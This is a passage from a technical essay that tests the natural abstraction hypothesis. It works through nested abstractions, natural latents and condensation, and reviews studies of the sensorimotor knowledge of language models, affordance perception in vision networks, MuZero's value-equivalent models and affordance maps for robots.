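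| Detail | Helps up close | Affects distant things | Concept expected if distance decides | Concept expected if close use decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | No | No | No |

The choice of reward could easily predetermine the result. Agents have no reason to learn detail 3 if they earn points only at close range, or detail 2 if they earn points only for distant predictions. The researchers would need to vary how much each kind of task counts and report the results across the whole range. They would also need a measure of concepts that does not depend on how often agents communicate them, such as whether an agent can reuse a detail in a new task after the object has gone. In a second stage, the agents could build their own amplifiers, and the researchers could record whether the agents form a concept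 of a detail before or after they begin to broadcast it.

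## Nested abstractions: a different summary for each distance

Every chunk of metal in a gear turning inside a gearbox carries information about the gear's speed. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth describes this information as localised to the gear, and he agrees with Filan that somebody outside the box would not have it. He treats the house with two antennas the same way. *The Simpsons* fills a cone of air in front of one antenna, and the episode is a natural abstraction only within that cone.

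These examples suggest a reply to the objection from close work. An iron atom is about a quarter of a nanometre wide, so in a gear five centimetres across, information about the rotation extends over 200 million atoms. Information that is local on the scale of the gearbox is therefore far-reaching on the scale of atoms. On this view, a mechanic and a driver use the same sort of concept, but the mechanic's summarises what matters over a shorter distance. The cook's concept may also fit. In hot butter, collisions erase information about a molecule's motion in far less than a millionth of a second, while the butter's colour stays nearly the same for several seconds. A second later, the earlier colour is one of the few facts about the butter that still help to predict anything.

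### Why the summaries nest

Let X be the detailed state of a thing and let F(d) be everything at least a distance d away from it. For each distance, let f_d(X) be the smallest summary that satisfies Wentworth's predictive criterion when F(d) plays the part of the far variables:

P(F(d) | f_d(X)) = P(F(d) | X)

Nested abstractions are a family of summaries, one for each distance, each keeping no more information than the summaries for shorter distances. They nest because, as with the layers in the Telephone Theorem, a summary that is enough to predict everything beyond one metre is also enough to predict everything beyond ten metres. The ten-metre summary can therefore be worked out from the one-metre summary, but usually not the other way round.

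Exact forecasts would require keeping detail that has almost completely faded, as in the earlier two-bit example, so an agent must tolerate some error. It might drop a bit once less than 1% of the information about it remains. If the bits are independent and travel separately, the summaries still nest, because information about a bit cannot increase with distance.

A limit on memory can break the nesting. Suppose bit A contributes 0.9 bits of information at one metre and at ten metres, while bit B contributes a full bit at one metre and nothing at ten. An agent with room for only one bit should keep B when acting at one metre and A when acting at ten. Neither summary can be calculated from the other. An agent with little memory may therefore have concepts that nest less neatly than the theory suggests.

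### Flat stretches in the curve

The state of a simplified gearbox consists of 1,033 independent fair bits. A thousand of them describe fine detail of the metal and vanish between 0.1 and 1 unit of distance. Thirty describe the angles and speeds of the gears and vanish between 10 and 100 units. The last three record which of eight speeds the driver has selected, and they remain at any distance. A second system also has three bits that remain at any distance, but its other 1,030 vanish throughout the range from 0.1 to 100 units. In both systems, the distances at which bits vanish are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale within each range.

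| Distance | Bits left in the gearbox example | Bits left in the second system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,033 | 1,033 |
| 0.3 | 556 | 869 |
| 1 | 33 | 690 |
| 3 | 33 | 526 |
| 10 | 33 | 346 |
| 30 | 19 | 183 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3 |

The gearbox's information-by-distance curve is flat from 1 to 10 units and again from 100 units onwards. An agent that cares about things 2 units away and one that cares about things 8 units away need the same 33 bits, so they can share a summary without agreeing on a distance. In the second system, the same two agents need 586 and 380 bits. Until that system's curve reaches its final three bits, no distance is a better choice for a summary than any other.

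Flat stretches would therefore mark natural scales. They would also explain Wentworth's claim that natural abstractions form a discrete set, since the gearbox has only a few distinct summaries, which agents at many distances share. The second system has over a thousand, each only slightly different from the next. Turbulent air is more like the second system. It contains eddies of every size from hundreds of metres down to about a millimetre, and the larger ones last longer, so information about the flow fades at many different rates.

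Wentworth's blankets give only an order from nearer to farther, so his theory doesn't define the distances needed to plot such a curve. If no information disappears between two layers, the curve between them is flat under any spacing, but the length of the flat stretch depends on the spacing. Gentle slopes are more ambiguous because their shape also depends on the spacing. The second system loses about half its bits by 3 units, but fewer than two bits between 90 and 91 units, so on an ordinary axis its curve drops steeply and then looks nearly level. It slopes evenly only on a logarithmic axis. Anyone who claims to have found a natural scale has to choose between metres, seconds and causal steps, and between equal differences and equal ratios.

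Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems*, instead measure the scale of a pattern by counting the components that take part in it. A "complexity profile" gives the amount of information at each scale. Three coins tossed separately have three bits at scale one and none at larger scales. Three coins fixed to a rod so that they always land alike have one bit at each of scales one, two and three. The total is three bits in both cases, in line with a rule in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) that the profile must add up to the sum of the components' separate uncertainties. This method needs no ruler, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a component.

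Whether the real world has natural scales is an empirical question. The philosopher William Wimsatt, in *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (1994), argues that it does. He describes levels of organisation as families of things, usually similar in size, that interact mostly with one another. People, for example, deal with tables, cars and other people, and rarely with cells or memory chips. Wimsatt had earlier drawn graphs of how regular and predictable things are at each size. He conjectured that the graph for our world has a high peak at the size of atoms and lower, broader peaks at larger sizes.

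*Size levels*, part of Carl Craver's essay *Levels* (2015), points out that nobody has tested this conjecture and that many causes act across scales. A five-millimetre louse attaches itself to a thirteen-metre whale, and planets attract single molecules into their atmospheres. Wimsatt himself expects exceptions. He thinks much of psychology and social science deals with "causal thickets", in which the connections are too dense to form clear levels. If he is right, natural scales may be harder to find in social interactions than in machines such as gearboxes.

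### Natural latents and the choice of parts

The conditions for a natural latent do not mention distance at all. Wentworth and Lorell begin with at least two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a candidate variable Λ:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

In the gearbox example, let X₁ be the full state at the source and X₂ the state 5 units away. Both contain the 33 surviving bits and are otherwise independent, so those bits are a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell describe the equivalent case in time, where a process conserves one component of its state over T steps and thoroughly scrambles the rest. The conserved component is then approximately a natural latent between the first state and the last.

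Partly faded detail causes errors whether or not Λ includes it. Suppose 100 bits reach a receiver, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If Λ includes them, somebody who sees only the receiver's copy is 47 bits short of knowing Λ. If Λ leaves them out, the source and the receiver share 53 bits that Λ doesn't explain. A flat stretch avoids both errors because few bits are partly faded there.

Guaranteed translation between agents depends on exactly these two conditions. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a concept that makes the two parts independent. Alice can be sure that her concept is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

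If Alice's concept satisfies the redundancy condition, she can work out its value from either part, X₁ or X₂. Once you know the value of Bob's concept, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, yet each part still determines the value of Alice's concept. Both can be true only if Bob's concept already determines Alice's. The redundancy condition is also necessary if this is to hold for any concept Bob could use. He could use X₁, since the parts are independent once you know one of them, and Alice's concept must then be a function of X₁. He could equally use X₂, so her concept must also be a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

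To illustrate how small errors carry through, Wentworth and Lorell imagine flipping a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, noting which side came up more often, and then repeating the procedure. The second batch of flips leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

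All of this assumes that Alice and Bob have agreed on the parts. If they choose two patches of air inside the antenna's cone, the episode of *The Simpsons* is a natural latent between them. If one patch is outside the cone, the patches may have nothing in common, in which case the natural latent is empty. When each of 1,000 rolls of a biased die is a separate part, the bias fails the redundancy condition as stated above, because a single roll does not reveal it. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other, so that the bias approximately satisfies the condition.

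So the summary depends on the choice of parts, as it did earlier on the choice of distance. Two agents who divide the world differently can both find natural latents, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they find the same ones.

### Condensation

A 30-bit summary also need not be divided into concepts. A reversible code could scramble the gears' angles and speeds together so that they still take up 30 bits but no single number describes any one gear. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) is a mathematical theory of how to divide information into separate concepts, and it can handle several scales at once.

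Abram Demski (2025), in his review *Condensation*, explains condensation with the example of an information desk. Clerks answer visitors' questions by consulting notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so it is better to put the equations in one notebook with both tags. If they were copied into two notebooks, the clerk would fetch them twice whenever a visitor asked about both subjects.

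In the theory, the questions are "given variables" and the notebooks are latent variables. *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) defines a latent's scope as the set of given variables it helps to describe. Every given variable must be recoverable from the latents whose scope includes it. A query's score is the total number of bits in all the latents whose scope overlaps it, and this can never be less than the joint uncertainty of the query's variables.

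In Kirchner's example, a coin toss decides whether three words will be about animals or tools. Each word is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". There are four bits in total, one for the topic and one for each word.

| Query | Least possible cost | Each word stored whole | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
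| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the correct scope minimizes the reading required for every query. If the topic is filed under words 2 and 3 only, word 1 needs its own copy of it, and anyone who asks about words 1 and 2 has to read the topic twice.

Eisenstat proved that if two agents' sets of latents both achieve the lowest cost for every query, the sets must correspond. For any scope, the latents each agent files there and at every larger scope containing it can, taken together, be calculated from the other agent's latents at those same scopes. When the costs are only close to the lowest possible, some information may end up in neighbouring scopes, and the correspondence is less exact.

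*A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains that natural latents are a special case of condensation. The topic in the example is a natural latent over the three words, because any word reveals it and the words are independent once you know it. Condensation can also represent several layers together. Gillen and Chiang use 36 points that form four clusters, which form two groups. One latent gives the centre of each cluster, another the centre of each group, and a third the shape that all the clusters share. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* proposes a similar hierarchy, from what kind of animal something is down to the details of one animal.

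Condensation keeps more near detail than natural latents do. It includes latents that contribute to only one given variable. Demski calls these "bottom" latents and believes Wentworth's theory leaves them out. If the given variables are the states of many locks, the code of one lock can be a bottom latent, while general facts about pins and cuts contribute to many of the variables. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski calls a related advantage "local relevance", meaning that a small part of the stored information is enough to answer a typical question, as when a locksmith looks up one lock without reading about the others.

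Demski notes that the theory ignores how much computation is needed and that some data have no good condensation. Kirchner adds that the theory gives no method for finding a good one. The scopes also depend on the given variables, which Demski suggests interpreting as "questions of interest to us", so a locksmith and a passer-by who start with different questions may arrive at different concepts, each with the correct scope.

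### When scales run together

Systems without flat stretches are difficult for Condensation too. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) gives the example of a visual scene with one latent for a tree's position and smaller ones for its branches. If the tree is much larger than any branch, an agent can work out the tree's overall shape without looking closely at a particular branch, and the two concepts separate cleanly. If the sizes are similar, the agent may need information about that branch to work out the tree's shape.

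The post also discusses a random walk, in which each coin toss decides whether to step up or down. Suppose Alice describes a walk of 1,000 steps by recording its position after 500 steps, then after 250 and 750, and so on in finer detail. Bob starts with the position after 400 steps, then adds those after 200, 700 and 550. None of Bob's first few numbers matches one of Alice's, but a few of his concepts together nearly determine one of hers. Somebody who knows Bob's positions at 400 and 550 can estimate Alice's position at 500 to within about 6 steps, compared with about 22 for somebody who knows nothing about the walk.

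This case falls between sharing concepts and having unrelated ones. Alice and Bob could understand each other with some effort, but neither could find one of their own concepts among the other's. The plan to find human concepts inside an AI system would be harder to carry out with a few-to-one match than with a direct one, but much easier than with no match.

### What picks the scale

The nested account works well for parts, tools and materials. A gear can be summarized by its rotation because its atoms hold together, and a sheet of sandpaper by its roughness because its patches are alike. These small summaries replace an enormous amount of detail over a wide range of distances. The account also explains why someone reading a screen can ignore the voltages that a chip engineer studies. Wimsatt observes that people usually notice a computer's hardware only when it causes a visible malfunction.

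When a curve has two flat stretches, which one an agent should use depends on the agent. Its body size determines some scales, as it did for the person and the ant at the four blocks, and its work determines others. A mechanic and a driver of the same size can still need different summaries of the same gearbox.

Research on control offers a more general answer. Ashby's law of requisite variety says that a controller needs at least as many possible responses as there are disturbances to counter. *From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) points out that this is true only if the disturbances and responses are of similar scale. A large controller doesn't need to respond to a microscopic change in its surroundings, and any number of tiny responses may fail to counter a large force. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* therefore looks for a measure by which a system that matches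 its environment is at least as complex as the environment at every scale. A crane might have as many possible positions as a locksmith's hand, but it can't pick a lock if those positions are 10 centimetres apart.

This supports the idea that agents need summaries at several scales, not only the outermost one. It also makes the agent part of the explanation, because the world supplies a list of scales and the agent's body and tasks determine which ones it uses. Wentworth could accept this, since he already expects weaker or narrower agents to use subsets of one set of concepts. But the original claim was stronger, because it was that the concepts themselves could be derived from what matters far away, without mentioning the agent.

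### Ten bits out of a thousand

Some actions work like amplifiers, making large effects far away depend on small details that the curve shows vanishing nearby. Suppose one gear in a car breaks, and a replacement will fit only if its teeth match the exact shape of the teeth next to it. That shape accounts for 10 of the thousand bits that vanish within one unit. If the replacement doesn't fit, the car stays in the garage, which matters to people many miles away.

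The 33-bit summary leaves out the shape of the teeth, so a mechanic who relies on it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making a gear that fits. The 1,033-bit summary includes the shape, along with 990 other bits of fine detail that do not help. The best summary for the job contains the 10 bits that describe the shape and perhaps a few from the outer layers, but it is not one of the nested summaries. No one could identify those 10 bits from the curve, because it would look the same if the fit depended on any other 10 of the 1,000 bits of fine detail.

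Condensation can handle this if the given variables include whether a particular replacement fits. The ten bits then belong in a latent whose scope includes that variable, and the irrelevant scratches don't. But the mechanic supplies that variable, and an agent that never repairs gearboxes would have no reason to include it. I think this is the main weakness of the nested reply. Distance can sort details by how long they last or how far they travel, but close work often depends on a few details that last no longer than the thousands around them.

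### Could any concept count against it?

A free choice of scale can also make the theory untestable. A defender can answer any critic's example of near detail by picking a distance short enough for that detail to count as far-reaching. Even the position of a single atom stays predictable for some tiny fraction of a second. If the scale can be chosen this freely, the theory would amount to the undisputed claim that people have concepts of things that last long enough to have some effect.

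Defenders of the hypothesis can avoid this by predicting that agents form concepts mainly of what survives along flat stretches, and by naming those stretches before looking at anyone's concepts. A common concept that covers an arbitrary 10 of the thousand near bits would then count against the hypothesis. So would a long flat stretch that capable agents ignore despite working at that scale every day. The hypothesis also implies that people agree more closely about concepts where scales are well separated, as in machinery, than where detail fades at every rate, as in turbulent air.

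Carpentry would be a good place to test this. Researchers could measure how far along a board, and how far ahead in time, they can predict its grain, moisture, knots and surface scratches. They would set the range of scales in advance, based on the size of a hand and the length of a typical job, and publish a list of the distinctions they expect carpenters to make. Other researchers who had not seen the list would then record what carpenters say and do at the bench. If many of the carpenters' distinctions fell on the slopes of the curve, the flat stretches would explain little about them.

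The researchers would also have to choose the parts in advance. When Kirchner looked for concepts shared across word positions in random passages from the web, none of the methods found any useful ones. Kirchner doesn't conclude that ordinary text lacks shared concepts, because a phrase can start anywhere in a random passage, so numbered positions may have been the wrong parts to compare. That caution is sensible for one experiment, but if defenders could blame the choice of parts after every failed prediction, they could protect the theory from evidence just as well as by adjusting the distance.

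## What neural networks learn from predicting and from acting

Researchers can train one neural network to predict and another to act, then compare which details each has kept. This is close to educating the same person twice with different aims, which nobody can do. If the networks differ, the cause may be the training goal, the data, or the body that one of them controls. Most published studies change more than one of these at once, so it is often hard to tell which caused the difference.

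A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, is an extreme case because it gets almost all its information from a distance. It learns mainly by predicting the next word in a collection of text, so its information about butter and locks comes only from what people have written. If communication filters out close-up detail, such a model should capture less about how things feel and how people handle them than about how large or pleasant they are.

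### What four language models knew about 4,442 words

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this with two existing sets of psychological ratings. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words for general qualities such as size, pleasantness and excitement. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses, including sensation inside the body, and through actions with each of five body parts.

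The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini the same questions about the 4,442 words in both sets. When a model generated the reply that it had no body, they changed the wording from what "you" experience to what "human beings" experience. They counted a model as matching people on a dimension if they found no evidence that its answers agreed with individual people's answers less than those people's answers agreed with one another.

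| Kind of rating | Example | Dimensions on which GPT-4 matched people | Matches for the other three models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| General qualities | How exciting is a flower? | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses | How much do people experience a flower by smelling? | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movement | How much do people experience a flower with the torso? | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the especially poor results on movement, and the ratings are consistent with both. One is that people may seldom write about which parts of the body they use, so the data would contain little about it. The other is that concepts of movement may depend on having moved, which requires a body.

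GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the dimensions that people's ratings link closely to sight, which include touch and how easy a thing is to picture. The strength of this link accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement across the 18 dimensions between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 26% between PaLM and Gemini.

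It is unclear whether training on images is why GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, because the models differ in many other ways and OpenAI has not published enough about their training to separate the causes. DeepSeek-V3, a later model that works only with text, performed about as well as GPT-4 when the same team tested it. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) found that models with image training did no better than others on the ratings for sight.

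The ratings fit the idea that text carries little information about contact with things. But they concern flowers in general, while near detail is usually about one flower in somebody's hand. People everywhere smell and hold flowers, so a defender of information at a distance could count facts about how flowers smell and feel as far-reaching, like the fact that locks everywhere have pins. The study therefore shows that some widespread facts were hard for the models of 2023 to recover from text, but it cannot show whether a model represents the detail of a particular thing.

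### Better ratings without a body

Later models have closed much of the gap in ratings. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to rate 751 English nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, touch, movement and emotion. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings; disagreement among people limits the possible correlation to about 0.87. Larger models did better, but in the two small models the team studied most closely, the sensory ratings were still far below the human level.

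Training on human ratings also helps. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) showed this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* They scored the model on whether words with similar human ratings also got similar ratings from the model. The score for English words rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after training on English ratings, and to 0.58 after training on Dutch ones. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also raised the score for movement from 0.11 to 0.35.

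So a model does not need a body to reproduce these ratings. But people with bodies supplied the ratings, and the extra training gave the model access to information that ordinary text conveys poorly. The training goal mattered too. When the researchers turned sensory ratings into questions and answers, training on them barely improved the model's own ratings, and it made no difference on 5 of the 11 dimensions.

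Chlapanis and colleagues found a much larger gap when they let the models choose what to mention. They gave each model 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind. They sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings, social life, and mere word associations. Each model's use of these categories had an average correlation with people's of at most 0.38 across the nouns, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Models gave too many word associations and mentioned feelings too rarely.

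Larger models did no better here, and neither did models trained on images. Part of the gap comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, since models without that training were somewhat closer to people. The original participants had answered in German, which might have exaggerated the difference, but a second experiment based on another study gave almost the same result. The best model scored 0.37 in that experiment, compared with 0.92 for people.

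These models can evidently give information about the senses when asked, but they don't draw on it as people do when describing a concept freely. Neither test involves action, so a model with perfect ratings could still have great trouble guiding a hand, as people with optic ataxia do.

### Seeing where one could walk or swim

Pictures show many nearby details that people rarely write down, such as where a path narrows or how steep a bank is. A network trained on pictures could therefore learn what a scene allows people to do, if its training rewarded learning this.

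*Humans and CNNs see differently* (Bartnik and Groen, 2023) reports early results from a study in which 152 people labelled 231 photographs of indoor and outdoor places online. The labels covered ways of moving, such as walking, cycling, swimming or climbing, as well as objects, materials, the type of place and its overall properties. The researchers then calculated how much each pair of photographs differed in each kind of label. Differences in objects, materials, type and overall properties were closely related, with an average correlation of 0.61. Differences in possible movements had an average correlation of only 0.30 with the rest. What a place contains therefore only partly predicts how people think they could move through it.

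Twelve people also looked at 90 of the photographs in a brain scanner. In three brain regions that respond to scenes, the patterns of activity matched the labels for possible movements more closely than any of the other labels. In three networks trained to recognise types of place, internal activity was related to every kind of label, but least to those for movement.

The full study, *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (Bartnik and colleagues, 2025), extended the comparison to networks with many other kinds of visual training. These networks also matched people's labels for objects better than their labels for movement. In the brain, information about movement was independent of objects, materials and type of place, and it was present whatever task people did in the scanner. Training networks directly on the movement labels brought them closer to people's judgements,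 as did adding a language model's descriptions of the possible actions, but none of the networks matched people fully.

In the University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025), Groen attributes the remaining difference to the body, arguing that people connect what they see to their experience of a physical world, which AI models cannot do because they exist only in a computer. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it included no network that had learned by moving. Movement labels improved the networks, so part of the original gap came from the training goal and the labels. The rest could come from too few labels, the design of the networks or the lack of a body. The study did include GPT-4, but much stronger models have appeared since. An earlier version of the paper, *Distinct representation of navigational action affordances in human behavior*, reports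 that the best match came from combining a vision network with a language model that handles images, so newer models of this type would plausibly do better.

Drawings of routes gave a similar result. In *Human and Deep Neural Network Alignment in Navigational Affordance Perception*, people drew the path they would take through each scene, and different people tended to choose similar paths. The activity of vision networks was only weakly related to these paths or to the area of floor, slightly more related to depth, and much more related to the objects present. One would expect this from networks that learned mostly to recognise things, because naming a chair requires no information about the gap beside it.

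Other results count against the idea that only a body can supply what these networks lack. Walbrin, Sossounov and colleagues studied the dimensions people use to tell tools and utensils apart, including how they handle them. CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, predicted these dimensions well. Captions and photographs must therefore contain quite a lot of information about how people use their hands.

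Predicting the result of a movement may be a better training goal than naming what is in a picture. The networks in *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* learn to predict what the eye will see when it moves to another part of a scene, so what they predict depends on an action. Their representations come to resemble those in the human visual cortex.

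*Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* similarly suggests that image networks may miss part of how people judge shapes because the networks had only processed finished images, whereas people can also draw. The paper also mentions evidence that networks reason better about space if they can draw lines and boxes on a picture.

In navigation, a training goal can even be enough to produce human strategies without a human body. Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025), in *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, studied how people reach a goal in places they have never seen. People used both the connections between neighbouring places and the directions between distant landmarks, and switched between the two at predictable points in the journey. Networks trained by reinforcement learning to find the shortest path used nearly identical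 strategies. So even a task with a distant goal led both people and networks to track information about their immediate surroundings.

### Keeping only what affects reward

Reinforcement learning research gives a precise account of what a network trained to act could safely ignore. A conventional world model predicts the next observation, for example every pixel of the next picture. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) argues that an agent with limited capacity should use that capacity for a model directly useful for planning.

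A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function v assigns a number to each state according to how much reward an agent can expect from there. For a given policy, the Bellman update computes the value of a state from the next reward r and the value of the next state s′:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

Here γ discounts later rewards, as in the model of near-body neurons. For a set of policies and a set of value functions, a model is value equivalent to the real environment if it gives the same update as the environment for every combination of a policy and a value function from those sets, even if it is wrong about everything else.

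The lock with five pins shows how much a value-equivalent model can leave out. Suppose the reward is 1 if the door opens and 0 if it doesn't, and each policy is to try one particular key. If the agent has only one key, the model must record whether that key fits. This takes about 0.002 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no. If the agent can try any of the 7,776 keys, the model must distinguish every code, which takes 12.9 bits. In both cases the model can leave out the colour of the door, although people can see it from across the street.

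Under value equivalence, a model therefore needs to keep only the details that affect reward, regardless of how far information about them spreads. It may need to keep a code that matters only in the doorway, but it can discard a colour that is visible everywhere if that colour doesn't affect reward.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* made the agent's memory depend on how varied its later games might be, and the set of policies has a similar role here. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) studies a version of the principle that drops the separate set of value functions and requires only that the model give each policy its true long-run value. If this holds for every policy that doesn't choose at random, an agent is guaranteed to be able to plan optimally. In the lock example, that still includes the policies for all 7,776 keys.

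The best-known program built on this idea is MuZero, which *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced. It learns three functions:

- s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t) turns the observations so far into a hidden state.
- (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) predicts the reward and the next hidden state after an action.
- (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ) estimates which actions are promising and how much reward will follow.

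MuZero searches through sequences of actions inside its learned model before it makes a move. Training compares its predicted rewards, values and action choices with what happened in real games and with the results of its own searches. Training does not require it to reproduce the picture on the screen. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as deliberately misspecified, in that it can predict value correctly while being wrong about what the agent would observe.

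Learning to predict the score can make a network keep small details as well as discard large ones. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The ball covers fewer than ten of the screen's 33,600 pixels, so a network that learns to reproduce the picture loses very little accuracy by leaving it out. A network that learns to predict the score cannot do well if it ignores the ball. In the Atari game Alien, MuZero scored 713,387 points, while the human player used for comparison scored 6,371.

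### Where MuZero's model is accurate

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether MuZero's model is value equivalent for most ways of playing, as its strong play might suggest. They used Breakout and two simpler tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and trained between 20 and 30 agents for each. They then compared the total reward that a chosen sequence of actions earned in the real environment with the total that the agent's model predicted for it.

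MuZero's model was generally not accurate enough to evaluate a policy, and it was less accurate the more the policy differed from the agent's own. This limits how much planning can improve the agent, because a better plan may involve actions whose results the model predicts wrongly. MuZero's search reduces this problem by favouring actions that the network already rates highly, for which the model is more accurate.

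The cause here is mainly the data. MuZero was trained almost entirely on the results of its own behaviour, so it learned which details mattered for that behaviour but little about what other actions would lead to. This doesn't contradict the theorem on general agents, since MuZero had learned to pursue a single reward in each task.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) examined MuZero's hidden states by also training the network to reconstruct its observations from them. It covered two board games, Gomoku and Go (on a small 9 by 9 board), and three Atari games. The model became less accurate the further ahead it simulated, but planning corrected many of the errors. The hidden states were better for the board games than for the Atari games, whose screens are more complex. The reconstruction training may have led the network to keep visual detail that ordinary MuZero would discard, so the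 results are less certain to apply to the original program.

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that minimising the usual measures of error for such models, including MuZero's, does not always produce the correct model and value function. Randomness can cause this. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the next state is worth 0 or 1. A correct model draws 0 or 1 at random, so its draw differs from the real toss half the time, and its average squared error is 0.5. A model that always predicts a state worth 0.5 has an average squared error of only 0.25. Minimising the error would therefore select the second model, although no state worth 0.5 exists.

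Both models give the right average value, but an agent using the second could not prepare a different response to each outcome. Voelcker and colleagues propose corrections. They find that models without randomness can be enough to predict values accurately, but that learning a calibrated random model still has advantages.

MuZero's successors keep the general idea. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several, including Stochastic MuZero, and still describes the original as an important bridge between learned models and planning.

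For the natural abstraction hypothesis, this research is better evidence about what an agent can ignore and still perform well than about what capable agents in general ignore. Wentworth expects a narrow agent to use only some of the available abstractions, and a program that plays one game is very narrow. Games are also small worlds in which almost everything is close to the player. The ball in Breakout is harder to explain with an account based on information at a distance, because its exact position matters only briefly. A few bounces later, that position affects the score only through whether the player hit the ball.

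### Where a robot should put its hand

Robots let researchers study goals, data and bodies together, in a world far more detailed than a game. Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Designers usually start with a network trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) reviews these systems and describes how some use affordances, which here depend on the robot's body. RoboPoint, for example, marks the points in an image where the robot should act and then converts them into positions in space.

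Knowledge from the web is in some respects a poor starting point for learning to act. *PAC Bench* (2025) tested whether models that answer questions about images could identify an object's affordances, the actions it allows. Llama 4 Scout, one of the better models, named at least one correct affordance in 40.9% of cases, averaged over web images and tasks for a humanoid robot. When an answer had to include every listed affordance, nearly all models scored close to zero. A rare exception was GPT-4.1, which scored 20% on home fixtures.

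The stricter test makes the models look weaker than they are, because a model that has an even chance of naming each of five affordances will name all five only 3% of the time. The low score for naming even one is stronger evidence of weakness. But that score may partly reflect unfamiliar camera views, since models that succeeded on web images did not always succeed on images from a robot's camera. The models tested are also from early 2025.

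The missing information is partly geometric. *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) compared how well large pretrained vision networks mark the parts of an object that support an action, such as the handle of a cup. Networks that represented three-dimensional shape better also marked these parts more accurately, and information about depth or the direction a surface faces strengthened this link. Some networks had also learned how people interact with objects, and they did about as well as methods that learn affordances from examples of people using things.

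The comparison suggests that knowledge of an object's shape and knowledge of its use are partly separate. A network can be good at one and weak at the other, so a single pretrained network that serves every task would have to learn both. A network doesn't strictly need a body to learn either, because it can learn shape from images and use from pictures of people's hands. But a picture of a human hand on a pair of scissors is of limited help to a robot with a two-fingered gripper.

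*AffordanceVLA* (2026) describes a robot model that produces an affordance map, which highlights where in the image the robot should act, before it chooses a movement. Given the same image with a different instruction, the model highlighted a different area, while instructions with similar meanings produced similar maps. The robot also stayed the same, so the goal alone changed which part of the scene the map highlighted. The network could still hold information about the whole scene and select from it when the instruction arrives, so this result does not show that the goal changed everything the network represented.

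*AffordanceVLA* first represented what the model should learn with a discrete code, which replaces each piece of an image with the nearest entry in a fixed list. It later switched to a continuous code because the labels needed more precision. A short list of codes does little harm if an agent only has to recognise a cup, but an agent that has to grip the handle may fail because of a difference too small for the list to include.

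Sometimes an image lacks the detail a task needs. Many vision networks take pictures 224 pixels wide. If such a picture shows 64 centimetres of a workbench, each pixel covers almost 3 millimetres. On a common house key, neighbouring depths of cut differ by about 0.6 millimetres, or a fifth of a pixel. No network, whatever its size or training goal, could reliably recover the code of a key on that bench from a single picture. A robot would have to use its body to collect the missing detail, by moving its camera closer or feeling the cuts with a sensor in its fingertip.

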